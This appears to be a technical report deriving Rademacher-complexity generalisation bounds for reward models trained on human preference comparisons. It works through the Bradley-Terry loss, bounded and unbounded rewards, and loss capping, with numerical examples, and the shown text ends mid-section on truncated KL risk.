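# Rademacher-complexity generalisation bounds for reward models trained on preference data

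## How reward models are trained, and what a generalisation bound says

A reward model is a function r(x, y) that scores a response y to a prompt x. Engineers fit it to comparisons in which a person has chosen the better of two responses, then train a language model to write responses with high scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Because the number of comparisons is finite, the reward model may fit them well partly by chance. Statistical learning theory provides generalisation bounds, which are inequalities that limit how far a function's average error on new data can exceed its average error on the training data. Many of these bounds use Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a family of functions can fit random noise.

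If a reward model fits 100,000 comparisons well, a standard generalisation guarantee can bound its error on new comparisons. This guarantee doesn't cover responses that a language model has learned to write because they score highly, unless further assumptions connect those responses to the training data.

### From comparisons to an optimised policy

In RLHF, a policy is a language model viewed as a probability distribution π(y | x) over responses y to a prompt x. A reference policy, usually a pretrained model fine-tuned on example answers, generates several responses to each prompt, and human raters mark which they prefer. Ouyang and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors for *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models. They gathered rankings of 4 to 9 responses for each of 33,000 prompts, which gave 6 to 36 pairs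 per prompt. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so a reward model cannot be expected to match every label. Datasets have since grown, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports about one million preference pairs in the recipe for Tülu 3, an openly documented language model.

The reward model itself is typically a language model with a small added layer that outputs a single number. Once it fits the comparisons, engineers look for a policy that maximises the average learned reward minus a penalty, β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference policy. For one prompt this divergence is

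KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y | x) log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)].

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. It is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. For example, a policy that produces only responses from the reference policy's rarest 1%, in their original proportions, has a divergence of log 100, or about 4.6 nats. Practitioners call the divergence they are willing to allow the "KL budget".

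Best-of-N is a simpler way to optimise that leaves the model's weights unchanged. It draws N responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the best-of-N policy's divergence from the reference policy is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, or 1.84 nats for N = 16. In this report, "the optimised policy" means the policy produced by either method. Current recipes add further stages, such as reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, but the theory below concerns only the stage that relies on human comparisons.

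### The Bradley-Terry model and its loss

Turning choices into scores requires an assumption about how raters choose. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, assigns each response a positive strength and sets the probability of preferring y to y' equal to the strength of y divided by the sum of the two strengths. If the strength of a response is exp(r(x, y)), this probability becomes

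exp(r(x, y)) / [exp(r(x, y)) + exp(r(x, y'))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−m)),

where m = r(x, y) − r(x, y') is the reward difference. The right-hand side is the sigmoid function, σ(m).

The loss follows from maximum likelihood. For n independent comparisons, let m_i be the reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. The probability of the observed choices is the product of the σ(m_i). Taking the logarithm, reversing the sign and dividing by n gives the average of log(1 + exp(−m_i)), where each term is the preference loss of one pair. Reward modelling is therefore logistic regression on reward differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it.

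If two responses have scores of 1.2 and 0.4, the reward difference is 0.8, and the predicted probability that a rater prefers the higher-scoring response is 1/(1 + exp(−0.8)) = 0.690. If the rater does prefer it, the loss is −log 0.690 = 0.371. If the rater chooses the other response, m is −0.8 and the loss is 1.171. If 0.690 is also the true frequency among raters, the average loss is 0.690 × 0.371 + 0.310 × 1.171 = 0.619, which is the lowest any reward model can achieve on this pair. A function that gives every response the same score has a loss of log 2 = 0.693 on any dataset. Theorists call an upper bound above 0.693 vacuous because a constant reward guarantees a lower loss without any data.

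The loss depends only on the reward difference, so adding a constant to every score does not change it, even if the constant differs between prompts. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pointwise or Pairwise* that a prompt-only term also leaves the optimal KL-regularised policy unchanged, so the ambiguity is harmless for optimisation. However, a raw score has no absolute meaning. Ouyang and colleagues had to set the zero point by hand, shifting the scores so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero.

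Real raters may not follow the Bradley-Terry model. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that when they don't, minimising the expected preference loss finds the Bradley-Terry probabilities closest to the true ones, as measured by KL divergence averaged over the pairs that raters compare. In the paper's simulations with 131,072 comparisons, the mean error in predicted preference probabilities was 0.028 when the Bradley-Terry model held and 0.066 when it did not, although the learned scores approached the same target in both cases. More data of the same kind cannot remove the error caused by this mismatch. A generalisation bound does not measure that error either, because it compares a model's loss on two sets of data and does not show whether a better family of models exists.

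### A gentle slope and no ceiling

The preference loss is log(1 + exp(−m)), where m is the reward difference. Its derivative with respect to m is −1/(1 + exp(m)), whose absolute value is always below 1. Changing the reward difference by one unit therefore changes the loss by less than one unit, which makes the loss 1-Lipschitz. The loss also has no maximum, because it is almost exactly −m when m is very negative.

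If the variable is instead the predicted probability p of the rater's choice, the loss is −log p. The absolute value of its slope is 1/p, which grows without limit as p approaches zero.

| Reward difference m | Probability p of the observed choice | Preference loss | Size of slope in m | Size of slope in p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 1.02 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 2 |
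| −4 | 0.018 | 4.018 | 0.982 | 55.6 |
| −10 | 0.000045 | 10.000 | 0.99995 | 22,027 |

The proof depends on whether the loss is treated as a function of predicted probabilities or of reward differences. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) use predicted probabilities, so they have to cap the logarithm and rescale the loss to lie between 0 and 1 before their analysis. They make the cap large enough that it should rarely matter, but a guarantee for the rescaled loss must be multiplied by the cap to return to the original units. Using reward differences keeps the slope of the loss at most 1, but the lack of an upper bound on the loss is still a problem.

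### What a uniform bound guarantees

The training loss is the average preference loss over the n training comparisons. The expected loss is the average over the distribution from which those comparisons came. For a reward model fixed in advance, the training loss converges to the expected loss as n grows, by the law of large numbers. But training uses the same comparisons to select the fitted model, so the model's training loss is biased downwards as an estimate of its expected loss.

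Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, a survey of the statistical theory, describe the usual remedy. One first specifies the hypothesis class, the set of all functions that training could have returned, such as every reward a given network architecture can represent with weights below a certain size. A uniform bound then controls the gap for all members of the class at once:

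with probability at least 1 − δ, every r in the class satisfies: expected loss ≤ training loss + ε.

The inequality holds for whichever member of the class the training algorithm selects. The confidence level, 1 − δ, refers to the random draw of the training set, so δ = 0.05 means that the inequality fails for at most 5% of such draws.

For losses between 0 and 1, Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin give a theorem that splits ε into a part for complexity and a part for confidence. With 100,000 independent comparisons and δ = 0.05, the confidence part is √(log(2/δ)/(2n)) = 0.0043. Tightening δ to one in a million only doubles it, to 0.0085, so at this sample size the usefulness of a bound depends almost entirely on the complexity of the class. The theorem requires a loss between 0 and 1 and independent comparisons, but the preference loss is not limited to that range, and comparisons that share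 a prompt are not independent. Ouyang and colleagues encountered this dependence in practice when they shuffled all pairs into one dataset and the reward model overfitted within a single pass.

### Rademacher complexity by hand

To measure complexity, attach to each of the n samples z_i a random sign s_i, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and ask how well the best function in the class F can line up with the signs. In the form that *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) uses, the definition is

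R_n(F) = E [ sup over f in F of (1/n) Σ_i s_i f(z_i) ],

where E averages over both the signs and the samples, and sup is the largest value that the class can reach. Leaving the samples fixed and averaging over the signs alone gives the empirical version. If a class can match any pattern of signs, a close fit to real labels is weak evidence, since the class would have fitted random labels equally well.

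A class with two members makes this concrete. Let one reward model favour longer responses and the other favour shorter ones, and take two pairs in which the longer response comes first. The reward differences are (1, 1) for the first model and (−1, −1) for the second. There are four equally likely patterns of signs:

- For (+, +), the model that favours length reaches (1 + 1)/2 = 1.
- For (−, −), the model that favours brevity also reaches 1.
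- For (+, −) and (−, +), both models get 0.

The average is 1/2. With only one of the models it would be 0, because there would be no choice of model to match to the signs. For a class that could produce all four patterns of differences, it would be 1. With the same two models and n pairs, the complexity is about √(2/(πn)), or 0.0025 for 100,000 pairs. It scales with the rewards, so doubling every reward doubles the complexity.

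If both raters preferred the longer response, the preference losses are (0.313, 0.313) for the first model and (1.313, 1.313) for the second. The four sign patterns give 1.313, −0.313, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25. Applying the loss has reduced the complexity from 0.5 to 0.25. It can never increase the complexity, because the slope of the loss is at most 1. This is a simple case of the contraction lemma, which *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) describes as the standard tool for moving from the complexity of the losses to that of the underlying functions.

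Papers define Rademacher complexity differently, which matters when comparing their results. *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities* (Bartlett and Mendelson, 2002), an early and influential treatment, multiplies the sum by 2 and takes its absolute value. Under that definition, the one-model class in the example has complexity 1 instead of 0, and the constants in the paper's theorems differ accordingly.

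### Three questions about a fitted reward model

Discussions of reward models often merge three questions, and evidence on one of them can be nearly worthless for another.

A uniform bound addresses whether a reward model has a low loss on new pairs from the same source as its training data. It relates the gap between the training loss and the expected loss on new pairs to the size of the dataset and the richness of the model class. A held-out set of comparisons can answer the same question for one finished model, without any complexity term. The same-source condition matters a great deal. Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on pairs from one of those datasets, UltraFeedback. The model trained on UltraFeedback ordered 82.2% of the test pairs correctly, while the one trained on HH-RLHF, a dataset that leans towards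 safety, ordered only 74.0% correctly, even though no policy optimisation had taken place.

A low loss is weaker evidence than it appears that the model's reward differences are accurate. Suppose the true difference for a pair is 0 and the model's is 4. The expected loss is then 1.33 above its minimum. If the true difference is 6 and the model's is 10, the same error of 4 adds only 0.0075, because both values predict near-certain agreement among raters. Errors on such pairs barely raise the loss, but an optimiser that maximises the reward will still respond to them.

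A reward model can have a low expected loss on comparisons and still be inaccurate on the responses of the optimised policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that the reward model is fitted to comparisons but used to train a policy. If the reference policy produces a certain type of response once in 100,000 times, at most 2 pairs in 100,000 would be expected to contain one. If the reward model overrates these responses by 20, the error adds at most 0.0004 to the expected loss, because the loss has a slope of at most 1. A policy that produces only these responses can have a KL divergence of just log 100,000 = 11.5 nats from the reference policy. With β = 1, and with these responses scoring 20 and ordinary ones around zero, the penalised objective is about 8.5 for this policy and around zero for the reference policy.

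Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that the gap can persist at any sample size. For rewards that are linear in d known features, the estimation error, measured along the directions that the data compare, shrinks in proportion to √((d + log(1/δ))/n). But for every n above 1, they construct a case, with a dataset that may change with n, in which the policy that always picks the highest-scoring response falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 in expected true reward. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, consider unlimited data from a fixed reference policy. If the hypothesis class does not contain the true human reward, the reward model that best fits the reference policy's responses is generally not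 the one that best fits the optimised policy's responses, and collecting more of the original comparisons does not remove the difference.

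## The bound when rewards are bounded

Suppose that every reward in the hypothesis class lies between −B and B. For n independent comparisons, the uniform bound then takes an explicit form. With probability at least 1 − δ, every reward r in the class satisfies

expected loss ≤ training loss + 2 R_n(M) + 2B √(log(1/δ)/(2n)).

Here M is the class of reward differences m_r(z) = r(x, y) − r(x, y'), one for each r, where z is a comparison in which the rater preferred y to y'. The argument below follows the full proof for reward models by Ackermann and colleagues, with slightly smaller constants.

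Write ℓ(m) = log(1 + exp(−m)) for the preference loss, L(r) for the expected loss and L̂(r) for the training loss. The proof concerns the largest gap in the class,

G = sup over r of [L(r) − L̂(r)].

G is random because it depends on which comparisons the raters saw. Symmetrisation and contraction limit its average over training sets. McDiarmid's inequality then limits how far G can rise above that average for the training set the engineers have.

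### The average gap

Symmetrisation starts from an imaginary second set of n comparisons, z'_1 to z'_n, from the same source. For any fixed r, the average loss on this "ghost" set has expectation L(r). Putting the ghost average in place of L(r) can only raise the expected supremum, because the maximum of an average never exceeds the average of the maxima. Therefore

E G ≤ E sup over r of (1/n) Σ_i [ℓ(m_r(z'_i)) − ℓ(m_r(z_i))].

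Since z_i and z'_i are independent draws from the same distribution, swapping them leaves the expectation unchanged. The swap flips the sign of the i-th term, so multiplying that term by a random sign s_i also leaves the expectation unchanged. Splitting the supremum into one part for each dataset then gives E G ≤ 2 R_n(ℓ∘M), where ℓ∘M is the class of losses.

This step assumes independence and a finite expected loss, but no upper limit on the loss. *Local Rademacher Complexities* (Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson, 2005) states the lemma for any class of functions. Where pairs share a prompt and so are not independent, a simple remedy is to average the losses of each prompt's pairs and let n be the number of prompts. The same argument then applies with this smaller n.

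Contraction replaces the losses by the reward differences. Take one comparison z_1, hold the other signs fixed, and let A(r) be the sum of the other terms. Averaging over s_1 = +1 and s_1 = −1 gives half of

sup over r and r' of [A(r) + A(r') + ℓ(m_r(z_1)) − ℓ(m_r'(z_1))].

Because ℓ is 1-Lipschitz, the difference between the two losses is at most |m_r(z_1) − m_r'(z_1)|. We can drop the absolute value because r and r' are interchangeable and the supremum covers both orders. This leaves the original expression with m in place of ℓ(m). Repeating this step for every comparison removes ℓ, so R_n(ℓ∘M) ≤ R_n(M). The argument assumes only that ℓ has Lipschitz constant 1.

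Together the two steps give E G ≤ 2 R_n(M), even when the loss is unbounded. But for an unbounded loss, the argument so far gives no guarantee for a particular training set.

### McDiarmid's inequality and the range of the loss

McDiarmid's inequality applies to a quantity computed from n independent inputs when replacing any one input changes the quantity by at most c. With probability at least 1 − δ, the quantity then exceeds its mean by at most c √(n log(1/δ)/2).

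Replacing one comparison changes each training loss by at most 1/n times the range of the loss, and G changes by no more than that. The proof needs a bounded loss at this step because otherwise a single comparison could change G by any amount, and no finite c would exist. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* makes the same point in its summary of the argument.

For rewards between −B and B, reward differences lie between −2B and 2B. The loss decreases in m, so its range is ℓ(−2B) − ℓ(2B). For any m,

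ℓ(−m) − ℓ(m) = log [(1 + exp(m)) / (1 + exp(−m))] = m,

so the range is exactly 2B. With B = 5, for example, the loss runs from 0.000045 to 10.000045. Setting c = 2B/n turns McDiarmid's inequality into the term 2B √(log(1/δ)/(2n)), which completes the proof. Ackermann and colleagues use the largest loss, log(1 + exp(2B)), instead of the range. The two are almost equal at B = 5, but at B = 0.5 the largest loss is 1.31 and the range is 1.

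### A linear reward on fixed features

Computing the bound numerically requires R_n(M) for a specific class. The simplest realistic case is a linear reward on fixed features, r(x, y) = ⟨w, φ(x, y)⟩, where φ might be the final hidden layer of a frozen language model. If ‖w‖ ≤ W and ‖φ(x, y)‖ ≤ R for all (x, y), then |r(x, y)| ≤ RW by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, so we can take B = RW.

The reward difference is ⟨w, d_i⟩, where d_i is the difference between the two feature vectors and has norm at most 2R. For fixed signs, the best w points along the signed sum of the d_i, so

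R_n(M) = (W/n) E ‖Σ_i s_i d_i‖ ≤ (W/n) √(E Σ_i ‖d_i‖²) ≤ 2RW/√n.

The middle step uses Jensen's inequality and the fact that the cross terms average to zero because the signs are independent. By Khintchine's inequality, the middle expression overstates the complexity by a factor of at most about √2 when the lengths of the d_i are fixed.

With RW = B = 5 and δ = 0.05, the two parts of the gap are as follows.

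| Comparisons n | Complexity part, 2 R_n(M) | Confidence part | Total gap (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.632 | 0.387 | 1.02 |
| 10,000 | 0.200 | 0.122 | 0.32 |
| 100,000 | 0.063 | 0.039 | 0.10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.020 | 0.012 | 0.03 |

At n = 1,000, the gap alone exceeds 0.693, the loss of a constant reward, so the bound is vacuous even if the training loss is zero. It remains vacuous until n reaches about 2,200. At n = 100,000, a reward model with a training loss of 0.50 has an expected loss of at most 0.60, which is below that of a constant reward. If n counts prompts, InstructGPT's 33,000 prompts would give a gap of 0.18 under the same assumptions. Both parts of the gap are proportional to the reward bound B, so doubling B requires four times as many comparisons for the same gap.

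The bound of 2R on the length of d_i is often loose. If the reference policy draws both responses to a prompt independently, the features they share cancel. For independent draws X and Y from one distribution, E[(X − Y)²] = 2 E[(X − E X)²], an identity that Lee and colleagues use to centre rewards within a prompt. Applying it to each feature limits the mean of ‖d_i‖² to 2R² instead of 4R², which reduces the complexity part at n = 100,000 from 0.063 to 0.045.

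The complexity does not depend on where the class is centred. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* shows that adding one fixed function to every member of a class leaves its Rademacher complexity unchanged, because that function's contribution averages to zero over the random signs. The complexity therefore depends on the radius of the set of allowed weights, not on their largest norm. An engineer could start from an older reward model, fitted to other data, and allow only small changes to its weights. The complexity term of the bound would then depend on the size of those changes, while the confidence term would still depend on the full range of the rewards.

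B = 5 can be too small for trained reward models. The reward models that Pukdee and colleagues trained on 10,000 pairs are linear in frozen features from a Llama model, with learned margins (reward differences) between 8.8 and 11.3 depending on the dataset. Rewards between −5 and 5 can differ by at most 10, so a margin of 11.3 requires B to be at least 5.6. For 10,000 independent pairs, the gap is then at least 0.36. For a neural network whose features also change in training, R_n(M) is much harder to bound, but the rest of the proof stays the same.

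### How close the fitted model comes to the best one

Engineers may also want to know how much they lost by having finite data, which is the excess loss L(r̂) − L(r°), where r̂ minimises the training loss and r° minimises the expected loss within the class. It splits into three parts:

L(r̂) − L(r°) = [L(r̂) − L̂(r̂)] + [L̂(r̂) − L̂(r°)] + [L̂(r°) − L(r°)].

The middle bracket is at most zero because r̂ has the lowest training loss. If training stops early, at a loss ε above the minimum, the bracket is at most ε. Ackermann and colleagues bound each of the outer brackets by the largest gap in either direction and obtain 4 R_n(M) plus a confidence term. But r° does not depend on the training data, so the last bracket involves a single fixed function and needs no complexity term. Hoeffding's inequality, the counterpart of McDiarmid's for simple averages, is enough. Allowing each outer bracket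 a failure probability of δ/2 gives

L(r̂) − L(r°) ≤ 2 R_n(M) + 4B √(log(2/δ)/(2n)).

In the running example at n = 100,000, the excess loss is at most 0.15 nats by this route and 0.21 with the doubled complexity term. Ackermann and colleagues also adapt their theorem to comparisons reweighted towards another policy, which multiplies both terms by the largest weight.

### Faster rates from local complexity

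Both bounds shrink like 1/√n, so making either one ten times smaller takes a hundred times as much data. The rate is this slow partly because the supremum runs over the whole class, including reward functions so poor that training would never select them. Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson measure complexity only among functions close to the best one, and call this local Rademacher complexity.

If the excess loss is small, r̂ must be close to r°, so only a small neighbourhood of r° matters. A small neighbourhood has lower complexity, which implies a smaller excess loss and therefore a smaller neighbourhood. Repeating this step leads to a fixed point, where the bound no longer shrinks the neighbourhood.

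For example, with linear rewards in d dimensions, the set of reward differences within mean squared distance ρ of the best one has complexity at most √(dρ/n), ignoring constants. The equation ρ = √(dρ/n) has the positive solution ρ = d/n. With d = 100 and n = 100,000, starting from ρ = 1 and repeatedly substituting ρ into the bound gives 0.032, 0.0056 and 0.0024, and the sequence approaches 0.001.

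Bartlett and colleagues set three conditions for a fast rate on the excess loss:

- The class contains a function with the lowest expected loss.
- The loss is Lipschitz in the prediction.
- The mean squared distance between any function and the best one is at most a constant times the excess loss.

For linear rewards with a limit on the weight norm, the preference loss satisfies all of them. A minimiser exists, the Lipschitz constant is 1, and the loss curves upwards everywhere, so moving away from the best reward difference always has a cost. The actual rate depends on the features. For linear classes in feature spaces of any dimension, Bartlett and colleagues bound the fixed point, up to constants, by the smallest value over h of

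h/n + √((1/n) Σ_{i>h} λ_i),

where the λ_i are the eigenvalues, in decreasing order, of the matrix of inner products between the samples' features, divided by n. Taking h = 0 recovers the slow rate of 1/√n. If the eigenvalues halve at each step, so that λ_i = 2^(−i), the expression at n = 100,000 drops from 0.0032 at h = 0 to 0.00016 at h = 14. For exponential decay in general, the rate is log n/n.

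The constants can cancel this gain. The loss has little curvature when the reward difference is large, so the curvature constant in the distance condition grows like exp(2B) and is about 44,000 at B = 5. In the general theorem of Bartlett and colleagues, the confidence term contains 26 times this constant times log(1/δ)/n, which comes to 34 nats at n = 100,000, compared with 0.15 for the slow bound. Bartlett and colleagues see no reason to think their constants are optimal, but the constants would have to be hundreds of times smaller to bring this term below the slow bound.

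Much of this penalty comes from measuring distance in reward differences. The theorem only needs the variance of the excess loss on a comparison, ℓ(m_r) − ℓ(m_r°), to be at most a constant times its mean. If the raters follow a Bradley-Terry model whose reward is in the class, a likelihood-ratio calculation shows that a constant of 2 + 2B is enough. This reduces the constant from 44,000 to 12 and the confidence term to about 0.016 nats. The complexity term still depends on the curvature constant, because contraction works on neighbourhoods of reward differences, and showing that a small excess loss implies a small neighbourhood reintroduces it.

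A squared loss has the same curvature everywhere and avoids the problem. Lee and colleagues (September 2026) apply a localised analysis to reward differences when raters give numerical scores instead of choices. For a finite class F of rewards bounded by F_max, with N_p prompts and N responses in total, their bound on the mean squared error, after centring rewards within each prompt, has the form

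(F_max²/N_p + (noise variance + F_max × largest score)/N) × log(|F|/δ),

up to numerical constants. Everything falls like 1/n, but the two sample sizes do different work. Collecting more responses per prompt reduces the part caused by noisy scores and leaves the part that depends on the number of prompts where it was.

Bartlett and colleagues also prove a bound that doesn't require curvature. For a loss between 0 and 1, the excess loss is at most a constant times (√(L* r*) + r*), where L* is the expected loss of the best function in the class and r* is the fixed point of the local complexity. This gives a fast rate when L* is close to zero, but disagreement among human raters usually keeps L* well above zero. If labels are perfectly consistent, L* can be tiny, but then the assumption of a fixed B breaks down.

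### Consistent labels drive the weights to infinity

The preference loss does not keep rewards between −B and B. Suppose some weight vector w orders every training pair as the raters did, so that ⟨w, d_i⟩ > 0 for all i. Doubling w doubles every reward difference and lowers every loss. As *Gradient Descent on Infinitely Wide Neural Networks* (2021) shows for logistic regression, the training loss then has an infimum of zero that no finite weights attain. So maximum likelihood has no solution, and any value of B taken from the fitted model depends on when training stopped.

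This happens in practice in at least two ways. First, the labels may come from a fixed rule. Ackermann and colleagues generated 278,496 pairs for their language-model experiments and labelled them with an existing reward model, always picking the higher-scoring response as the winner instead of sampling from the Bradley-Terry probabilities. Any class that contains the labelling reward and all its multiples can fit such labels perfectly. Second, there may be at least as many features as comparisons. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025) points out that if the n feature vectors are linearly independent, some weight vector separates the data whatever the labels are. Disagreement between raters then prevents separation only if they judged the same pair.

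Gradient descent approaches infinity slowly. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that the direction of the weights converges to the one with the largest margin, meaning the direction that makes the smallest reward difference per unit of weight as large as possible. The convergence is only logarithmic in time. If γ is that margin and η the step size, *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) gives a lower bound on how far the weights have moved in this direction after t steps:

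[log t + log(ηγ²/2)] / γ.

With η = 1, γ = 0.1 and feature differences of length at most 1, the weight norm is at least 39 after 10,000 steps and at least 85 after a million. With 100,000 comparisons and δ = 0.05, the bound on the generalisation gap for weights of norm at most W is 0.0102 W. The bound is therefore at least 0.40 nats after 10,000 steps and at least 0.87 after a million. It becomes vacuous as training continues, even though the training loss keeps falling.

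The growth is a problem for the expected loss as well as for the proof. If 5% of new pairs are in the wrong order, with an average reward difference of −10, they add 0.5 nats to the expected loss, and doubling the weights adds another 0.5. Soudry and colleagues observe that continued training can still be worthwhile when the validation loss is rising, because the direction of the weights may keep improving. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) accordingly explains generalisation in this setting with margin-based bounds, which depend on the direction of the weights and not on their norm. Those bounds limit how often the model puts a new pair in the wrong order, but they don't limit the size of the rewards. The size affects policy optimisation because, with a fixed KL penalty β, doubling every reward has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving β.

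### The price of an unknown norm

The class must be fixed before anyone sees the data, so an analyst cannot repair the bound by inserting the fitted model's norm. A union bound over norm levels solves this problem. The analyst chooses an increasing list of ceilings B_0, B_1, B_2, … in advance and allows ceiling k a failure probability of δ/((k + 1)(k + 2)). These probabilities add up to δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ the bound holds for all the ceilings at once. After training, the analyst uses the lowest ceiling that is at or above the fitted model's norm.

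The bound is looser because the ceiling is usually somewhat higher than the model requires and because log(1/δ) in the confidence part becomes log(1/δ) + log((k + 1)(k + 2)). In the running example, with RW = 5 known only after training and n = 100,000, ceilings at 1, 2, 4 and 8 raise the gap from 0.10 to 0.19. Ceilings 10% apart, also starting at 1, raise it to 0.13. The logarithm grows so slowly that a very long list of ceilings loosens the bound only a little more.

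The repaired bound still grows with the norm, so it is too loose to be useful once the weights are very large. But it holds for every checkpoint of a training run, so an engineer can pick the checkpoint where the training loss plus the gap term is smallest. In the example with a margin of 0.1, if the weights point in the direction with the largest margin, the training loss is at most log(1 + exp(−0.1 W)). With ceilings 10% apart, the bound on the expected loss is lowest near W = 19, at 0.39 nats. By a million steps the bound has risen to at least 1.2 nats.

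## Extending the bound to an unbounded loss

The proof of the bound for rewards between −B and B fails if B is infinite, because McDiarmid's inequality requires a limit on how much one comparison can change G, the largest gap in the class, and unbounded rewards remove that limit. Reversing a rater's choice on one pair changes the loss on that pair by exactly the size of the reward difference. If that difference is 50,000 and there are 100,000 pairs, the average loss changes by 0.5 nats.

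Any guarantee for an unbounded loss has to assume something about comparisons that the training set may not contain. Suppose a reward model assigns a difference of −1,000,000 to one comparison in a million and does well on all the others. The rare comparisons add 1 nat to the expected loss, but about 90% of datasets with 100,000 comparisons contain none of them, and so contain no evidence of the error. The methods below differ mainly in what they assume.

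### Finite text, normalised features and log-ratios

A single reward function is usually bounded, because a language model has a finite vocabulary and maximum prompt and response lengths, which allow only finitely many prompts and responses. A uniform generalisation bound needs one limit on the rewards across the whole class, which also requires a limit on the weights.

The resulting limit is often too large to use. A hidden state with 4,096 coordinates, rescaled by the model to a root mean square of 1, has length 64, so a linear reward with weight norm 1 lies between −64 and 64. With B = 64, n = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, the complexity part of the earlier bound is 0.81 and the confidence part is 0.50, so the bound is vacuous. Yet a hidden state that points in a random direction relative to the weights typically has a reward of about 1 in absolute value, which is 1/64 of the limit.

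Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a case with no formal limit. It fits a policy to the comparisons without training a separate reward model, by putting an implicit reward into the preference loss:

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)].

Because a probability cannot exceed 1, this reward is at most β log(1/π_ref(y | x)), but it has no lower bound. Training can lower the loss on a pair by making the rejected response less likely, and the log-ratio tends to minus infinity as that probability approaches zero. Limits on the network's outputs help little, because the log-probabilities of the tokens add up. If every token has a log-probability of at least −50, then with β = 0.1 the guaranteed lower bound for a 1,000-token response is −5,000. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) cites a warning from earlier work that DPO can overfit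 when the preferences are deterministic. In that case nothing in the data stops the log-ratios from growing.

A linear reward on Gaussian features is a convenient test case for the methods below. Let u be the feature vector of the first response shown minus that of the second, where the k = 100 coordinates of u are independent standard normals. As before, d is the preferred response's feature vector minus the rejected one's, so d is either u or −u. The class contains every weight vector of norm at most W = 1. For a fixed weight vector of norm 1, about 95% of reward differences lie between −2 and 2, but the differences are unbounded.

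Symmetrisation and contraction still apply, so the complexity part is

2 R_n(M) ≤ 2W √(E‖d‖²/n) = 2W √(k/n),

which is 0.063 for 100,000 comparisons. This equals the complexity part in the earlier example with B = 5, where the confidence part was 0.039. Only the confidence part needs a new argument.

### Capping the loss

The simplest repair replaces ℓ(m) with min(ℓ(m), C) for some cap C. The capped loss lies between 0 and C and is still 1-Lipschitz in the reward difference, so the earlier proof applies with C in place of 2B. To return to the original loss, one adds back the average amount that the cap removed. With probability at least 1 − δ, every r in the class then satisfies

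expected loss ≤ training loss + 2 R_n(M) + C √(log(1/δ)/(2n)) + sup over r of E max(ℓ(m_r) − C, 0).

The last term is the bias from capping the loss at C. In the Gaussian example with C = 5, this bias is below 0.00001 for every weight vector in the class. The confidence part is 0.019, half its value for bounded rewards with B = 5.

The result is weaker if we assume only that the mean square of the reward difference is at most 1 for each model. The inequality max(a − C, 0) ≤ a²/(4C) then limits the bias to 0.72/C. Raising the cap C reduces the bias but loosens the confidence part. Their sum is smallest, at 0.105, when the cap is about 13.6. This minimum shrinks only like n^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as much data.

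This argument uses the cap only in the proof. Training on the capped loss would produce a different reward model. The gradient is zero for pairs whose loss exceeds the cap, so gradient descent would stop correcting the pairs on which the model is most wrong. The capped loss also understates how much these pairs contribute to the average loss. If 0.1% of pairs have a loss of 500 nats, they add 0.5 nats to the average, but with a cap of 10 nats they add only 0.01.

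Another option is to clip the rewards themselves to the range from −B to B, which also limits what a policy can gain from an overrated response. But which responses are clipped then depends on the arbitrary zero point of the scores for each prompt. Two responses that both score above B become tied, even if the comparisons clearly favour one of them.

### What rescaling hides

Barreto and colleagues cap their loss at a high value before rescaling it to lie between 0 and 1. The high cap keeps the bias small, but it also shrinks the differences between reward models' rescaled losses. With a cap of 20 nats, a constant reward has a rescaled loss of 0.035. A rescaled gap of 0.05, or 1 nat, is therefore vacuous because it exceeds the constant reward's loss.

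How much a large cap loosens the bound depends on the concentration inequality. In a bound that uses the range of the loss, the cap multiplies the term that falls like 1/√n. Barreto and colleagues instead use Bernstein's inequality, whose main term depends on the variance of the loss. In their bound for raters, expressed in the original units, the cap therefore affects only a term that falls faster than 1/√n.

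### The truncated KL risk

One can also cap the error in predicted probabilities, which is usually measured by the KL divergence of the predicted from the true preference probabilities, averaged over comparisons. This divergence is the excess loss relative to the true probabilities, and it is infinite if the model gives probability zero to a choice that raters sometimes make.

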